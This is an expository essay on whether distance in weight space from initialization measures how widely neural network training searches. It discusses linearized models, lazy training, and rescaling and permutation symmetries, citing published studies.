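# Does Euclidean distance in weight space measure how widely neural network training searches?

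## Distance from initialization and the question of how widely training searches

A neural network computes an output f(x, θ) from data x, such as the pixels of an image, and a long list θ of adjustable numbers, the weights, which determine what the network does with the data. Training starts from a setting of the weights θ₀, called the initialization. This is usually random, but in fine-tuning, where people adapt a network that already works, θ₀ is the pretrained weights. Gradient descent then measures how badly the outputs miss their targets (the loss), finds the direction of change in the weights that lowers the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy, and the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

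A network with a million weights can be represented as a point in a million-dimensional space, and training moves that point. The distance from initialization is the straight-line distance between the point's starting position and its current one. It is simple to compute and requires no data. People also use it to judge how widely training searched. They reason that training can only have searched a few functions close to the initial one if the weights hardly moved, and must have explored more widely if they moved far. This section examines whether the distance supports either conclusion.

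### The straight line and the path

The Euclidean distance from initialization is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each weight's current and starting values.

distance = ‖θ − θ₀‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² )

*Generalization in Deep Networks* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives a reason to measure distance from the initialization rather than from zero. As a network gets larger, its random starting points lie farther from zero and from one another, so the distance from zero mostly reflects the size of the random draw rather than the effect of training.

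Path length is the summed length of all the steps. If a network with two weights starts at (0, 0) and moves to (3, 0), then to (3, 4), then to (0, 4), the steps have lengths 3, 4 and 3, so the path length is 10, while the distance from initialization is 4. One more step of length 4 returns the weights to (0, 0), which makes the path length 14 and the distance zero. The network then computes what it computed at the start, although it has been through three other settings. Path length can never be smaller than the distance, and the example shows that it can be larger by any factor.

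Noise is one reason to expect path length to exceed distance from initialization in real training. If the steps of SGD were a random walk over flat ground, 10,000 steps of length 1 would give a path length of 10,000 but a distance of about 100, because a random walk's distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found even slower growth when they trained image classifiers. In the early phase, when a high learning rate made the steps large, the distance grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps added the same amount of distance. They compare this to a particle wandering over random hills that take it longer and longer to cross.

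In one small network, though, the individual weights did not wander off and come back. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) plots each weight's net displacement against the total distance it travelled. The two rose together along a line, and no weight travelled far but ended up close to where it started.

### A straight-line stand-in for the network

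If the weights move only a little, simple calculus gives a good approximation to what the network becomes. Let ∇f(x, θ₀) be the gradient of the output at initialization: a list with one entry per weight, each entry being the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight changes. The linearized model adds up these effects as if the rates never changed:

f_lin(x) = f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

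The model is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated curve in x. The tangent space is the set of all functions that the linearized model can express:

{ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · Δ, for every possible list of weight changes Δ }

The tangent kernel takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their gradients (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up):

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀)

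All of this is easier to see on a network with one neuron. Let f(x) = v·tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and let both weights start at 1. The gradient has two entries, tanh(x) for v and x·(1 − tanh²x) for w, so the linearized model is

f_lin(x) = tanh(x) + Δv·tanh(x) + Δw·x·(1 − tanh²x)

At x = 1 the neuron's starting output is 0.762. If both weights rise by 0.1, the true output becomes 0.881, and the linearized model is very close at 0.880. If v stays at 1 and w instead rises from 1 to 3, the true output is 0.995, but the linearized model gives 1.602, which this neuron cannot reach with v at 1.

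The tangent space of this neuron is the set of functions of the form (1 + Δv)·tanh(x) + Δw·x·(1 − tanh²x), where Δv and Δw can be any real numbers. This space and the set of functions the neuron can compute each contain functions that the other lacks, so the tangent space is not a small neighborhood inside that set. For example, Δv = −1 and Δw = 1 give a curve that rises and then falls back towards zero as x grows, which no choice of v and w produces. The neuron can also compute tanh(3x), which is not in the tangent space.

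The kernel values are K(1, 1) = 0.756, K(1, 2) = 0.794 and K(1, −1) = −0.756. A small gradient step that raises the output at x = 1 by 0.0100 therefore also raises the output at x = 2 by about 0.0105 and lowers the output at x = −1 by 0.0100. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel for networks in general in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and noted the difficulty that it normally changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights.

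Jacot and his coauthors proved that the kernel stays at its initial value throughout training as the network's width goes to infinity, where width is the number of neurons in the hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, then showed that a sufficiently wide network, trained with a small enough learning rate, stays close to its own linearized model throughout. Such networks are over-parameterized, with far more weights than they need to fit the training data, so a great many settings of the weights fit it equally well.

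### From a length to a search

Some people infer from results like these that training searches narrowly. The LessWrong post *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* says this most directly, arguing that since the weights of large networks barely change, the models that training "searched over" are approximately just those in the tangent space.

The opposite inference, that training has searched widely if it ends far from the initialization, grew out of a practical problem with large batches. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six classifiers with small batches of 256 examples and again with large batches holding a tenth of the training data. Training accuracy was nearly the same on most of the networks, but the large-batch versions did worse on test data, by as much as five percentage points. One explanation they thought their data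 supported was that large-batch training lacks the "explorative" character of small-batch training and settles on the solution closest to the initialization. A later survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), reports that small-batch solutions lie 3 to 10 times as far from the initialization as large-batch ones.

Hoffer and colleagues pointed out that, with the same number of passes through the data, runs with smaller batches take more steps and therefore move farther. When they gave the large-batch runs as many steps as the small-batch runs, and adjusted the learning rate and the normalization, the gap in test accuracy disappeared. They still thought distance mattered, because training may have to move far from its starting point to find wide minima (broad regions of low loss), which they assumed do better on new data. But the ratio of 3 to 10 now seems to reflect, at least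 in part, the difference in the number of steps.

The argument also has a gap that better experiments of this type would not close. People want to know the breadth of search, meaning how many different candidate functions training effectively chose among. A training run visits one setting of the weights per step rather than comparing candidates side by side, so a run of 10,000 steps visits about 10,000 settings whether they lie close together or far apart. Breadth therefore has to depend in some way on where training could have ended up, while distance depends only on where it did. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) come close to connecting the two when they remark that SGD is discouraged from sampling a large volume of weight space because it stays near its start and follows a path of limited length. But a volume of weight space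 is not a number of functions, and they also warn that a change in the weights may be a poor proxy for a change in the function.

### What a better measure would need

A measure of how widely training searches must stay at zero when the weights change but the function does not. Such a change is called a symmetry, and even the one-neuron network has one. Changing its weights from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) leaves every output the same, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) and the two minus signs cancel. But the Euclidean distance between the two settings is 2.83.

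A measure of how widely training searches would also have to reflect small weight changes that have large effects. Suppose the same neuron starts at w = 1 and v = 0.01 and sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. Moving v to −0.01 reverses the classification of every input except zero. The distance moved is 0.02, less than a hundredth of the distance for the earlier sign flip, which did not change the neuron's output.

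Euclidean distance also makes it hard to compare how widely two networks searched. A hundred weights that each move by 0.1 give a distance of 1, and so do a million weights that each move by 0.001. Nothing in the definition of Euclidean distance gives a reason to count these as the same amount of searching. Even two runs of one architecture are hard to compare if one took more steps.

### Five runs from one start

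An early experiment shows how little we can conclude from the distances alone. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained five copies of a small image network with 819,557 weights to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. All five started from the same initialization, and the only deliberate difference was the order in which they received the training examples. All of them reached zero error by epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and their weights kept changing after that while the error stayed flat.

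The five copies ended far apart, with roughly the same distance between every pair, and all five were about equally far from zero. Lipton then trained one network for 10 epochs, until it got only about 1 percent of the training examples wrong, and cloned it five times. The clones spread out in the same way.

If distance measures exploration, each copy searched widely and found its own solution. Lipton concluded that the copies had reached different local minima (points where every small change of the weights raises the loss) and took their equal spacing as a sign of strong symmetry in weight space. But the number of dimensions is enough to explain the equal spacing. In a space of 819,557 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular. If the copies each drift a distance r from their common start in unrelated directions, every pair will end up about 1.41r apart, whatever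 the shape of the loss.

Random walks also vary mostly along a few directions, nearly as much as training paths do, so this pattern need not indicate orderly movement. Lipton found that two directions accounted for 81 percent of the variance along a training run, and ten directions for 96 percent. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) calculated the corresponding shares for a random walk. In the limit of a long walk in very many dimensions, the k-th direction accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which gives about 76 percent for two directions and 94 percent for ten.

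Lipton reported distances and error on the data, which aren't enough to tell whether the five copies learned different functions or the same function with different weights. Later evidence is mixed. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that small networks on MNIST are stable from initialization, meaning that runs with different data orders end at solutions joined by a straight line along which error does not rise. If Lipton's network behaved like those, his five distant solutions all lay in one connected region.

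*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested larger networks that classify small photographs. The team took two identical copies of a network, changed as little as one weight in one copy at the start, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. The copies diverged, and the loss rose steeply along the straight line between their final weights. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower this barrier, which suggests, but does not prove, that the two had learned different functions. Barriers tended to be higher between copies that were farther apart, but in fine-tuned language models the team found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height.

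## The case that a small distance means a narrow search

The best argument for judging a search by distance relies on the model obtained by linearizing the network around its initialization. If the weights end close to the initialization, the trained network should be close to this linearized model. Training can then only have picked a function in or near the tangent space, which was already fixed by the initialization.

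In the theory of wide networks, a small distance in weight space implies that the network stays nearly linear in its weights only if its output does not curve too sharply as the weights change. Whether networks that work well are close to linear is a separate dispute, and experiments have done more than theorems to settle it.

### Why the weights of a wide network barely move

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, work through a network simple enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, n hidden neurons and one output:

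f(x) = (1/√n) · Σᵢ vᵢ · tanh(wᵢx)

Each vᵢ is set to +1 or −1 at random and never changes. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, which start as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Dividing by √n keeps the starting output at a moderate size, because the sum of n terms with random signs is of order √n.

A small change δᵢ in one weight changes the output by about

(1/√n) · vᵢ · x · (1 − tanh²(wᵢx)) · δᵢ

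so a single neuron has hardly any influence. But training can move every weight in the direction that helps, and then the effects add up instead of cancelling. Suppose each weight moves by 1/√n in its helpful direction, and x and the slope of tanh are of order one. Each neuron then contributes about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and all n of them together change the output by about 1.

The error of the linearized model comes mainly from the second-order term:

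½ · (1/√n) · Σᵢ vᵢ · x² · tanh″(wᵢx) · δᵢ²

Here tanh″ is the second derivative of tanh, and its absolute value never exceeds 0.77. Each δᵢ² equals 1/n, so the sum over n neurons is at most of order one. The factor in front of the sum reduces the correction to at most about 1/√n.

With n = 10,000, each weight moves by 0.01. The distance from initialization is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, about 1 percent of the initial weights' norm of about 100. The second-order correction is also about 1 percent of the change in output. For tanh at x = 1 it is slightly less, because the output changes by about 0.61 and the correction is at most 0.004. The correction is usually even smaller, since the random signs vᵢ make most of it cancel.

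| Neurons | Movement of each weight | Distance from initialization | Norm of initial weights | Correction, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

As the network gets wider, the individual weights move less and the linearized model becomes more accurate. But the Euclidean distance is 1 in every row, so the distance alone does not distinguish the network with a 10 percent correction from the one with a 0.1 percent correction.

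### Distance matters only together with curvature

What improves from row to row is the curvature. The Hessian H of the output is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights, and for a list of weight changes Δ the second-order term obeys

|½ · Δᵀ H Δ| ≤ ½ · ‖H‖ · ‖Δ‖²

where ‖H‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In this network ‖H‖ falls as 1/√n while the distance ‖Δ‖ stays where it is. Liu and colleagues therefore reject the common explanation that wide networks are nearly linear because their weights change so little. The weights do change little one at a time, but the size of the second-order term depends on their combined Euclidean movement, which doesn't shrink.

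They also show that the distance cannot shrink as the number of weights grows. To correct an error of |f(x, θ₀) − y| on an example with target y, the weights must move a distance of at least that error divided by the largest gradient norm along their path. If the error starts at 1 and the gradient norm never exceeds 1, the distance must be at least 1, however many weights there are.

The same movement can also accompany a large departure from linearity. Suppose the wide network's output f passes through one more tanh, giving g = tanh(f). If training moves f from 0 to 1, g rises to 0.76, but the linearized version of g gives 1. Adding neurons does not close this gap. Liu and colleagues prove that near-linearity fails in general for wide networks with a non-linear output, and that a narrow layer in the middle of a wide network usually destroys it too, even though each weight may still move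 only slightly.

Training can move a network away from its linearized model and still search narrowly, among candidates that the initialization fixed. In the tanh(f) example, the hidden neurons have hardly changed, and every function within reach is close to tanh of some function in f's tangent space.

### Output scale and lazy training

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that near-linear training doesn't require a wide network, or even a neural network. The paper introduced the term "lazy training" for runs in which a model and its linearized version follow nearly the same path until training stops. Almost any model will train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number α.

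A model with one weight shows the mechanism. Let h(w) = w² − 1 and start at w = 1, where the output is 0 and the linearized model is 2(w − 1). The goal is to make α·h(w) equal 1. With α = 1, the weight has to move 0.414, and the linearized model predicts 0.5. With α = 100, h only has to reach 0.01, so the weight moves 0.00499, and the linearized model predicts 0.005. Moving the weight by the predicted distance gives an actual output of 1.25 in the first case and 1.0025 in the second. The linearized model is more accurate in the second case because training covers a much shorter piece of the same curve.

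Chizat and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the output starts at exactly zero and training lasts for a fixed time, the distance from initialization and the gap between the outputs of the real and linearized models both shrink at least as fast as 1/α. The gap between the two models' weights shrinks faster, as 1/α². They also proved a version with no limit on training time, for models with enough weights to fit any target near the starting output and a loss that is bowl-shaped as a function of the output.

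This theorem is the strongest support for reading distance as a sign of laziness, since both quantities fall together. But it compares versions of one model that differ only in α. To compare different models, Chizat and colleagues derived a criterion called κ (kappa), which for squared loss is

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

where y* is the target, Dh(w₀) is the gradient of the output at initialization and D²h(w₀) is the second derivative. They obtained it by comparing two effects of one small gradient step, the fraction by which the loss falls and the fraction by which the gradient changes. If κ is much smaller than 1, the loss can fall a long way before the gradient changes noticeably, so training is lazy. A large κ doesn't rule out lazy training, because the criterion is sufficient but not necessary.

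The distance that training needs to cover is roughly the initial error divided by the size of the gradient, which means that

κ ≈ distance × (curvature ÷ gradient)

A short distance therefore makes κ small only if the curvature is not large compared with the gradient. In the one-weight model, the curve w² − 1 and the straight line 2(w − 1) have the same output and slope at w = 1. To reach an output of 1, the weight must move 0.41 on the curve and 0.5 on the line. But κ is 0.5 for the curve and zero for the line, so the curve departs from its linearization even though its weight moves less.

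Liu and colleagues used κ to separate two ways in which training becomes lazy. Multiplying the output by α has the same effect as dividing the targets by α, so a large α makes the initial error tiny and the weights barely need to move. In the wide networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the initial error stays of order one, and κ falls because the curvature falls. Both kinds of model end up lazy, but the distance the weights move shrinks towards zero in rescaled models and stays roughly constant in wide ones.

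Distance works very well in one comparison, between two networks that have the same number of neurons but scale their outputs differently. Suppose the wide network's sum is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n. Each weight must now move by about 1 to change the output by 1. With 10,000 neurons, the distance is then about 100, which is as large as the norm of the initial weights and a hundred times the distance under the 1/√n scaling. Chizat and colleagues showed that with the 1/n scaling, which theorists call the mean-field scaling, their bound on κ no longer goes to zero as the network widens. The hidden neurons keep moving under this scaling, so the network with the shorter distance is the lazy one.

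### Lazy networks do worse at classifying images

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training hurts performance. In one experiment, a small "teacher" network with three hidden neurons generated the target outputs, and a "student" network with 20 hidden neurons learned to reproduce them from 15 examples. They made the student lazy by enlarging its initial weights, which has the same effect as raising α. With small initial weights, the student's neurons turned until they lined up with the teacher's. With large ones, they barely moved, but the student still fitted the examples almost perfectly. In a larger version with 100-dimensional inputs, error on new data rose with the size of the initial weights until it reached the error of the linearized model.

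This is good evidence that a small distance means a narrow search. Both student networks fitted their examples, but the one whose weights moved little never recovered the three neurons that had produced the data.

The image experiments trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. As α rose from 1 to 10 million, the test accuracy of VGG-11, a standard network, dropped substantially and then levelled off. A widened VGG-11 classified 89.7 percent of test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7 percent with lazy training. For a widened ResNet, another standard design, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 percent. Older methods that learn no features reach 82 to 84 percent.

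Part of that gap arose because the lazy networks fit their training data poorly. They got only 61 and 55 percent of their training images right, although they had more than enough weights to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues traced this to poor conditioning, which means that gradient descent makes very slow progress along some directions in the tangent space. They cite a specially designed linearized convolutional network that avoids the problem and reaches 77.4 percent. So the tangent space contains better functions than their lazy networks found, but none in their comparison matches ordinary training.

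They accept that standard networks become lazy as their width goes to infinity, but claim that the well-performing networks people use in practice are far from that limit. Anyone who infers a narrow search from small weight changes in a good image classifier therefore has to explain why the classifier does so much better than its linearized version.

### The tangent space as the list of candidates

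The 2021 post *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* revises that hypothesis to claim that training searches the tangent space. The popular version of the hypothesis, which the post criticizes, holds that a large random network already contains a smaller network that is decent at the task, and that training strengthens this winning ticket and suppresses the rest. The post expresses doubt that a random network contains anything that recognizes dogs. It keeps the idea of a ticket chosen at the start but puts the tickets in the tangent space.

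The argument treats each training example as an equation, which the weights satisfy if the network's output on that example equals its target. For small weight changes, these equations are approximately linear. In an over-parameterized network they have many solutions, each of which gives a function in the tangent space that fits the data. Training selects one of these solutions more or less at random.

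Even if all of this is right, "narrow" is a slightly misleading word for such a search, because the tangent space of a very wide network is large enough to fit almost any set of labels. The argument establishes that the initialization fixed the candidates in advance, but not that there are few of them. How many functions lie within a short distance is a separate question.

A comment under the post proposed a direct test of whether the point of lowest loss in the tangent space does as well as ordinary training. Chizat and colleagues had already run a similar test on CIFAR-10, and the linearized networks did much worse. But gradient descent had not reached the lowest loss, so a supporter of the post could fairly call the test incomplete.

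Critics of the post's picture objected that networks confined to the tangent space cannot learn features. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the output at x = 1 changes by 0.61 while no hidden neuron's response changes by more than 0.01, and as the width goes to infinity, the individual neurons stop changing. A neuron that responds to cars would have to be there at initialization, which is about as unlikely as the ready-made dog recognizer. Pretraining would also be nearly useless. If the tangent kernel never changes, training on one task can only give the next task a different starting function. That helps when the old function happens to agree with the new targets on unseen inputs, and it hurts if the sign of those targets is reversed. Real pretraining is useful far more widely.

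A weighted sum of hidden responses can change much more than any single response. The output is such a sum, and it changed by 0.61 when no hidden response changed by more than 0.01. Other weighted sums might change as much, and researchers who study the inside of networks often find features in such sums, so checking only individual neurons could miss changes in those features. Most sums change far less, though. If random signs replace the vᵢ in the example, the sum typically changes by less than 0.01.

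The defender is also right that a first task can have some influence on a second without changing the kernel, because when many solutions fit the second task, the starting function affects which of them gradient descent reaches. But this influence depends on the old outputs resembling the new targets. It doesn't give the network a wheel detector that it can use as evidence for a car in one task and against a boat in another.

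The critics are right about the mathematics of the infinitely wide limit. The remaining question is how close working networks are to that limit, and direct measurements of the tangent kernel are better evidence on this than distances are.

### How far trained networks move

Nagarajan and Kolter measured the distance in networks with four hidden layers that they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It stayed about the same or fell as they made the layers wider, apart from a slight logarithmic rise in some of the widest networks. This fits the calculation above, where the distance is 1 at every width.

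The distance grew with the share of labels that the researchers had replaced at random. It also grew with the number of training examples m, typically at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4, so ten times as many examples would make the distance 1.8 to 2.5 times as long.

A linearized model shows why noisy labels should have this effect. Consider the neuron v·tanh(wx) with both weights at 1. Its gradients at the inputs x = 1 and x = 2 are similar. In the linearized model, raising both outputs by 0.1 requires moving the weights a distance of 0.12. Raising one output by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 requires a distance of 0.61, because the weight changes must rely on the small difference between the two gradients. Random labels often require opposite outputs for similar inputs, so the weights must move farther to fit them. The distance reflects how hard the labels are to fit with these gradients,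 and the number of candidates is the same in both cases.

Nagarajan and Kolter defined capacity more carefully than by distance alone. In their definition, the effective capacity of a training procedure is a set of weight settings in which training from one particular initialization will almost certainly end, over random draws of the training data. This comes closer to the breadth of search than most definitions do, because it concerns where training could have ended up, but it is still a set of weights rather than functions. The ball they measured contains this set, and they asked whether the solutions might occupy a much smaller region inside the ball.

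They hoped that a short distance would explain why huge networks do well on new data. For networks whose hidden neurons are linear, they proved an upper bound on how well the functions within distance r can match random signs. This bound doesn't depend on width, but it grows as (r + 1)^d, where d is the number of layers. With five layers, increasing r from 1 to 3 raises that factor from 32 to 1,024. They left open whether a similar bound holds for ordinary, non-linear networks.

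*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) showed that in some over-parameterized settings, every uniform-convergence bound (a guarantee that covers a whole set of functions at once) is too weak to be useful. So even a correct proof that training stays in a small ball may not explain why the trained network works on new data.

### A letter drawn in the weights

Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, showed visually how little weights can change during training. In the matrix of weights between a network's two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, they set every weight to zero except those inside the shape of a letter "a". They then trained the network to recognize handwritten symbols from 369 classes. After 1,000 epochs the letter was still legible, and the network had reached about the same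 training loss as networks without a mark.

When they repeated this with 256 neurons per layer, the letter gradually faded, then disappeared when the loss suddenly shot up. Networks with more than about 300 neurons per layer did not break down this way. In all their experiments, they never saw a network reach a good minimum far from its starting point. They hypothesized that SGD can only find good minima near the initialization and cannot effectively explore more than a small region around it.

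The picture is weak evidence for that hypothesis because the letter's legibility depends on how much each weight changes compared with its initial size, which was at most 0.077 in this matrix. If each of the 262,144 weights moved by 0.01, the letter would still be easy to read, and the distance would be 5.1. Their numerical measure, the root mean square change per weight, has the same limitation. It equals the distance divided by the square root of the number of weights, so it falls in wider networks even if the distance stays constant.

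Overshooting is another likely explanation for the link between long distances and failure. Jesus and colleagues attribute the sudden rise in loss to steps that overshot, and a series of such steps will both ruin a network and carry its weights far away. The link therefore doesn't show that training can't reach good solutions far away. The experiments covered only small, fully connected networks on three simple datasets, and the researchers said they still had to check other architectures and harder tasks.

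### Distance as exploration

In 2017, Hoffer and colleagues noticed that continuing to train at a high learning rate kept improving accuracy on new data, even while the error on held-out images did not change. The benefit seemed to accompany greater distance from initialization, so they suggested using that distance to decide when to lower the learning rate.

They compared training to a particle moving over random hills. The farther the particle has to go, the higher the hills it has to cross, and crossing a hill takes a time that is exponential in its height. They measured distance growing logarithmically with the number of steps, which matches the version of this model in which a distance d takes about exp(d) steps. Doubling the distance then squares the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. They argued informally that a minimum of width d also takes about exp(d) steps to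 reach, because the weights have to travel at least that far.

The 2021 survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* repeats their findings but notes that the extra steps they prescribed for large batches use up the time large batches were meant to save.

The logarithmic curve alone doesn't show that training was exploring, because a weight that goes straight downhill can produce the same curve. Suppose a single weight w starts at zero and has loss e^(−w). Gradient descent with very small steps moves it to log(1 + t) after time t, so it travels 2.4 by time 10, 4.6 by time 100 and 6.9 by time 1,000. This landscape has no hills or alternative minima, and the weight slows down only because the slope gets gentler. The loss functions used to train classifiers have a tail of the same shape.

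Hoffer and colleagues have evidence that noise was important in their runs. The average step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random variation between steps. But the distance covered by consistent steps grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the distance covered by random ones grows with the square root of that number. If the noise in each step is 100 times the size of the average step, both contribute equally to the distance after 10,000 steps. Their networks also contained normalization layers, which can let weights drift outward without changing the function.

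## Rescaling and permutation: distant weights that compute the same function

In networks without normalization layers, weights can also move far without changing the function. Many of these networks use ReLU neurons, where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). So if we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) by c, and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

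### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

With w = 1 and a = 1, the neuron f(x) = a·ReLU(wx) computes ReLU(x). Multiplying w by 100 and dividing a by 100 leaves the function unchanged but moves the weights (w, a) from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01), a distance of about 99. Changing a from 1 to −1 instead moves the weights a distance of only 2 but flips the sign of every non-zero output. Because the scaling factor can be any positive number, two weight settings that compute the same function can be arbitrarily far apart.

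Rescaling also affects how much a short move can change the function. The weights (0.01, 100) give ReLU(x) again, but a move of length 0.01 takes w to zero and switches the neuron off for every input. From (1, 1), the shortest move that does this has length 1.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling to challenge the idea that flat minima do better on new data. One common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Suppose the neuron has to output 1 at x = 1 and the loss is ½(aw − 1)². At a minimum, where aw = 1, the largest eigenvalue is w² + a². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), so the second minimum is about 5,000 times sharper even though both settings compute the same function.

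Dinh and his coauthors proved that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian in a ReLU network has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily sharp. They also proved that the region of nearly constant loss around a minimum has infinite volume, which makes all minima equally flat by that measure. The proofs don't show that training ends up at these copies.

### Reordering the neurons

The order of the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't affect the function either. If two neurons swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! (512 × 511 × … × 1) equivalent orderings, or about 10^1166. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count 10^3498 for a network with three such layers and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

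These copies are far apart. A reordered list of weights θ′ contains the same numbers as θ, so it has the same norm, and

‖θ − θ′‖² = ‖θ‖² + ‖θ′‖² − 2 θ·θ′ = 2‖θ‖² − 2 θ·θ′

If the weights are independent random draws centred on zero and the permutation moves every neuron, θ·θ′ is close to zero compared with ‖θ‖², so the distance between θ and θ′ is about √2‖θ‖. Two unrelated random networks of the same size are also about √2 times their norm apart, so we can't tell a reordered copy from an unrelated network by its distance.

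The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1 and its outgoing weights are both 1, so its weight vector has norm 2. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, which moves the weight vector a distance of about 2.83, or √2 times its norm, without changing the function.

### The query-key symmetry of attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a larger family of symmetries in their attention layers. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions in a text, and the score sets how strongly the vector at one position affects the result at the other. The layer multiplies the vector x at one position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, multiplies the vector y at the other position by a matrix W_K to get a key, and takes their inner product:

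score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

Now choose any invertible matrix M, replace W_Q by M W_Q, and replace W_K by (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K. The score becomes

xᵀ W_Qᵀ Mᵀ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K y

where Mᵀ and its inverse cancel. Rescaling gives a ReLU neuron one free number, but if the queries have 64 entries, M has 4,096. Some transformers rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position before comparing them. In those models only some choices of M cancel.

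The same algebra applies to linear networks, which apply one weight matrix after another with no non-linear step between them. When the matrices are square and invertible, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that the weights with zero loss can form disconnected pieces, and that reordering neurons can move a network from one piece to another. For example, if two single weights must multiply to 1, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both work, but no continuous path of solutions joins them, because a weight would have to pass through zero.

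### Loss barriers between trained networks

Researchers test whether two networks are equivalent up to reordering by following the straight line between their weights. At each point on the line, they compare the loss with a blend of the two end losses in the same proportions. The largest excess is the loss barrier:

barrier = max over t from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)] }

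Two weight settings that compute the same function can have a high loss barrier between them. Halfway along the straight line between the two orderings of the |x| network, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero everywhere. If the loss is the average squared error at x = 1 and x = −1, it rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, so the barrier is 1.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that reordering could remove the barriers between most of the solutions SGD finds if the networks are wide enough. They first measured barriers without reordering, using several kinds of network and four small-image datasets. With one hidden layer, the barrier was 0.02 on MNIST and 0.80 on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in a hundred classes. For the deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-18,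 it was between 0.84 and 0.99 on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, both networks had a barrier of 0.90, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly because there were far too many neuron orderings to search. They made copies of one trained network by randomly shuffling its neurons, then compared the barriers between the copies with the barriers between independently trained networks. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers were similar. This only weakly supports the conjecture, because networks that had learned different functions could also have high barriers between them. Entezari and colleagues proved the conjecture only for sufficiently wide, untrained networks with one hidden layer and random weights.

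Ainsworth and his coauthors searched for the orderings directly. Their fastest method, weight matching, keeps network A fixed and looks for the reordering π of network B that minimizes ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖. On MNIST this removed the barrier between two independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10 it removed the barrier between two ResNets if they were wide enough, but not at the standard width. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the largest reduction in the barrier was 67 percent.

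Two networks can compute different functions even when aligning them removes the loss barrier between them. On MNIST, the average of the two aligned networks did better on test data than either one, whereas averaging exact copies would have changed nothing. A zero barrier shows only that the networks along the line between the two have equally low loss. Even if every run ends in one basin (a connected region of low loss), training could still have selected among many functions inside it.

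A barrier that survives alignment is also hard to interpret, because much of it can come from the averaging itself. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues found in *REPAIR* (2022) that the responses of neurons in an averaged network vary too little. If two matched neurons have responses with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75 percent of that variance, and deep networks repeat the averaging in every layer. Rescaling the inputs to the averaged neurons cut the barrier by 74 percent for ResNet50 on ImageNet and by 90 percent for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

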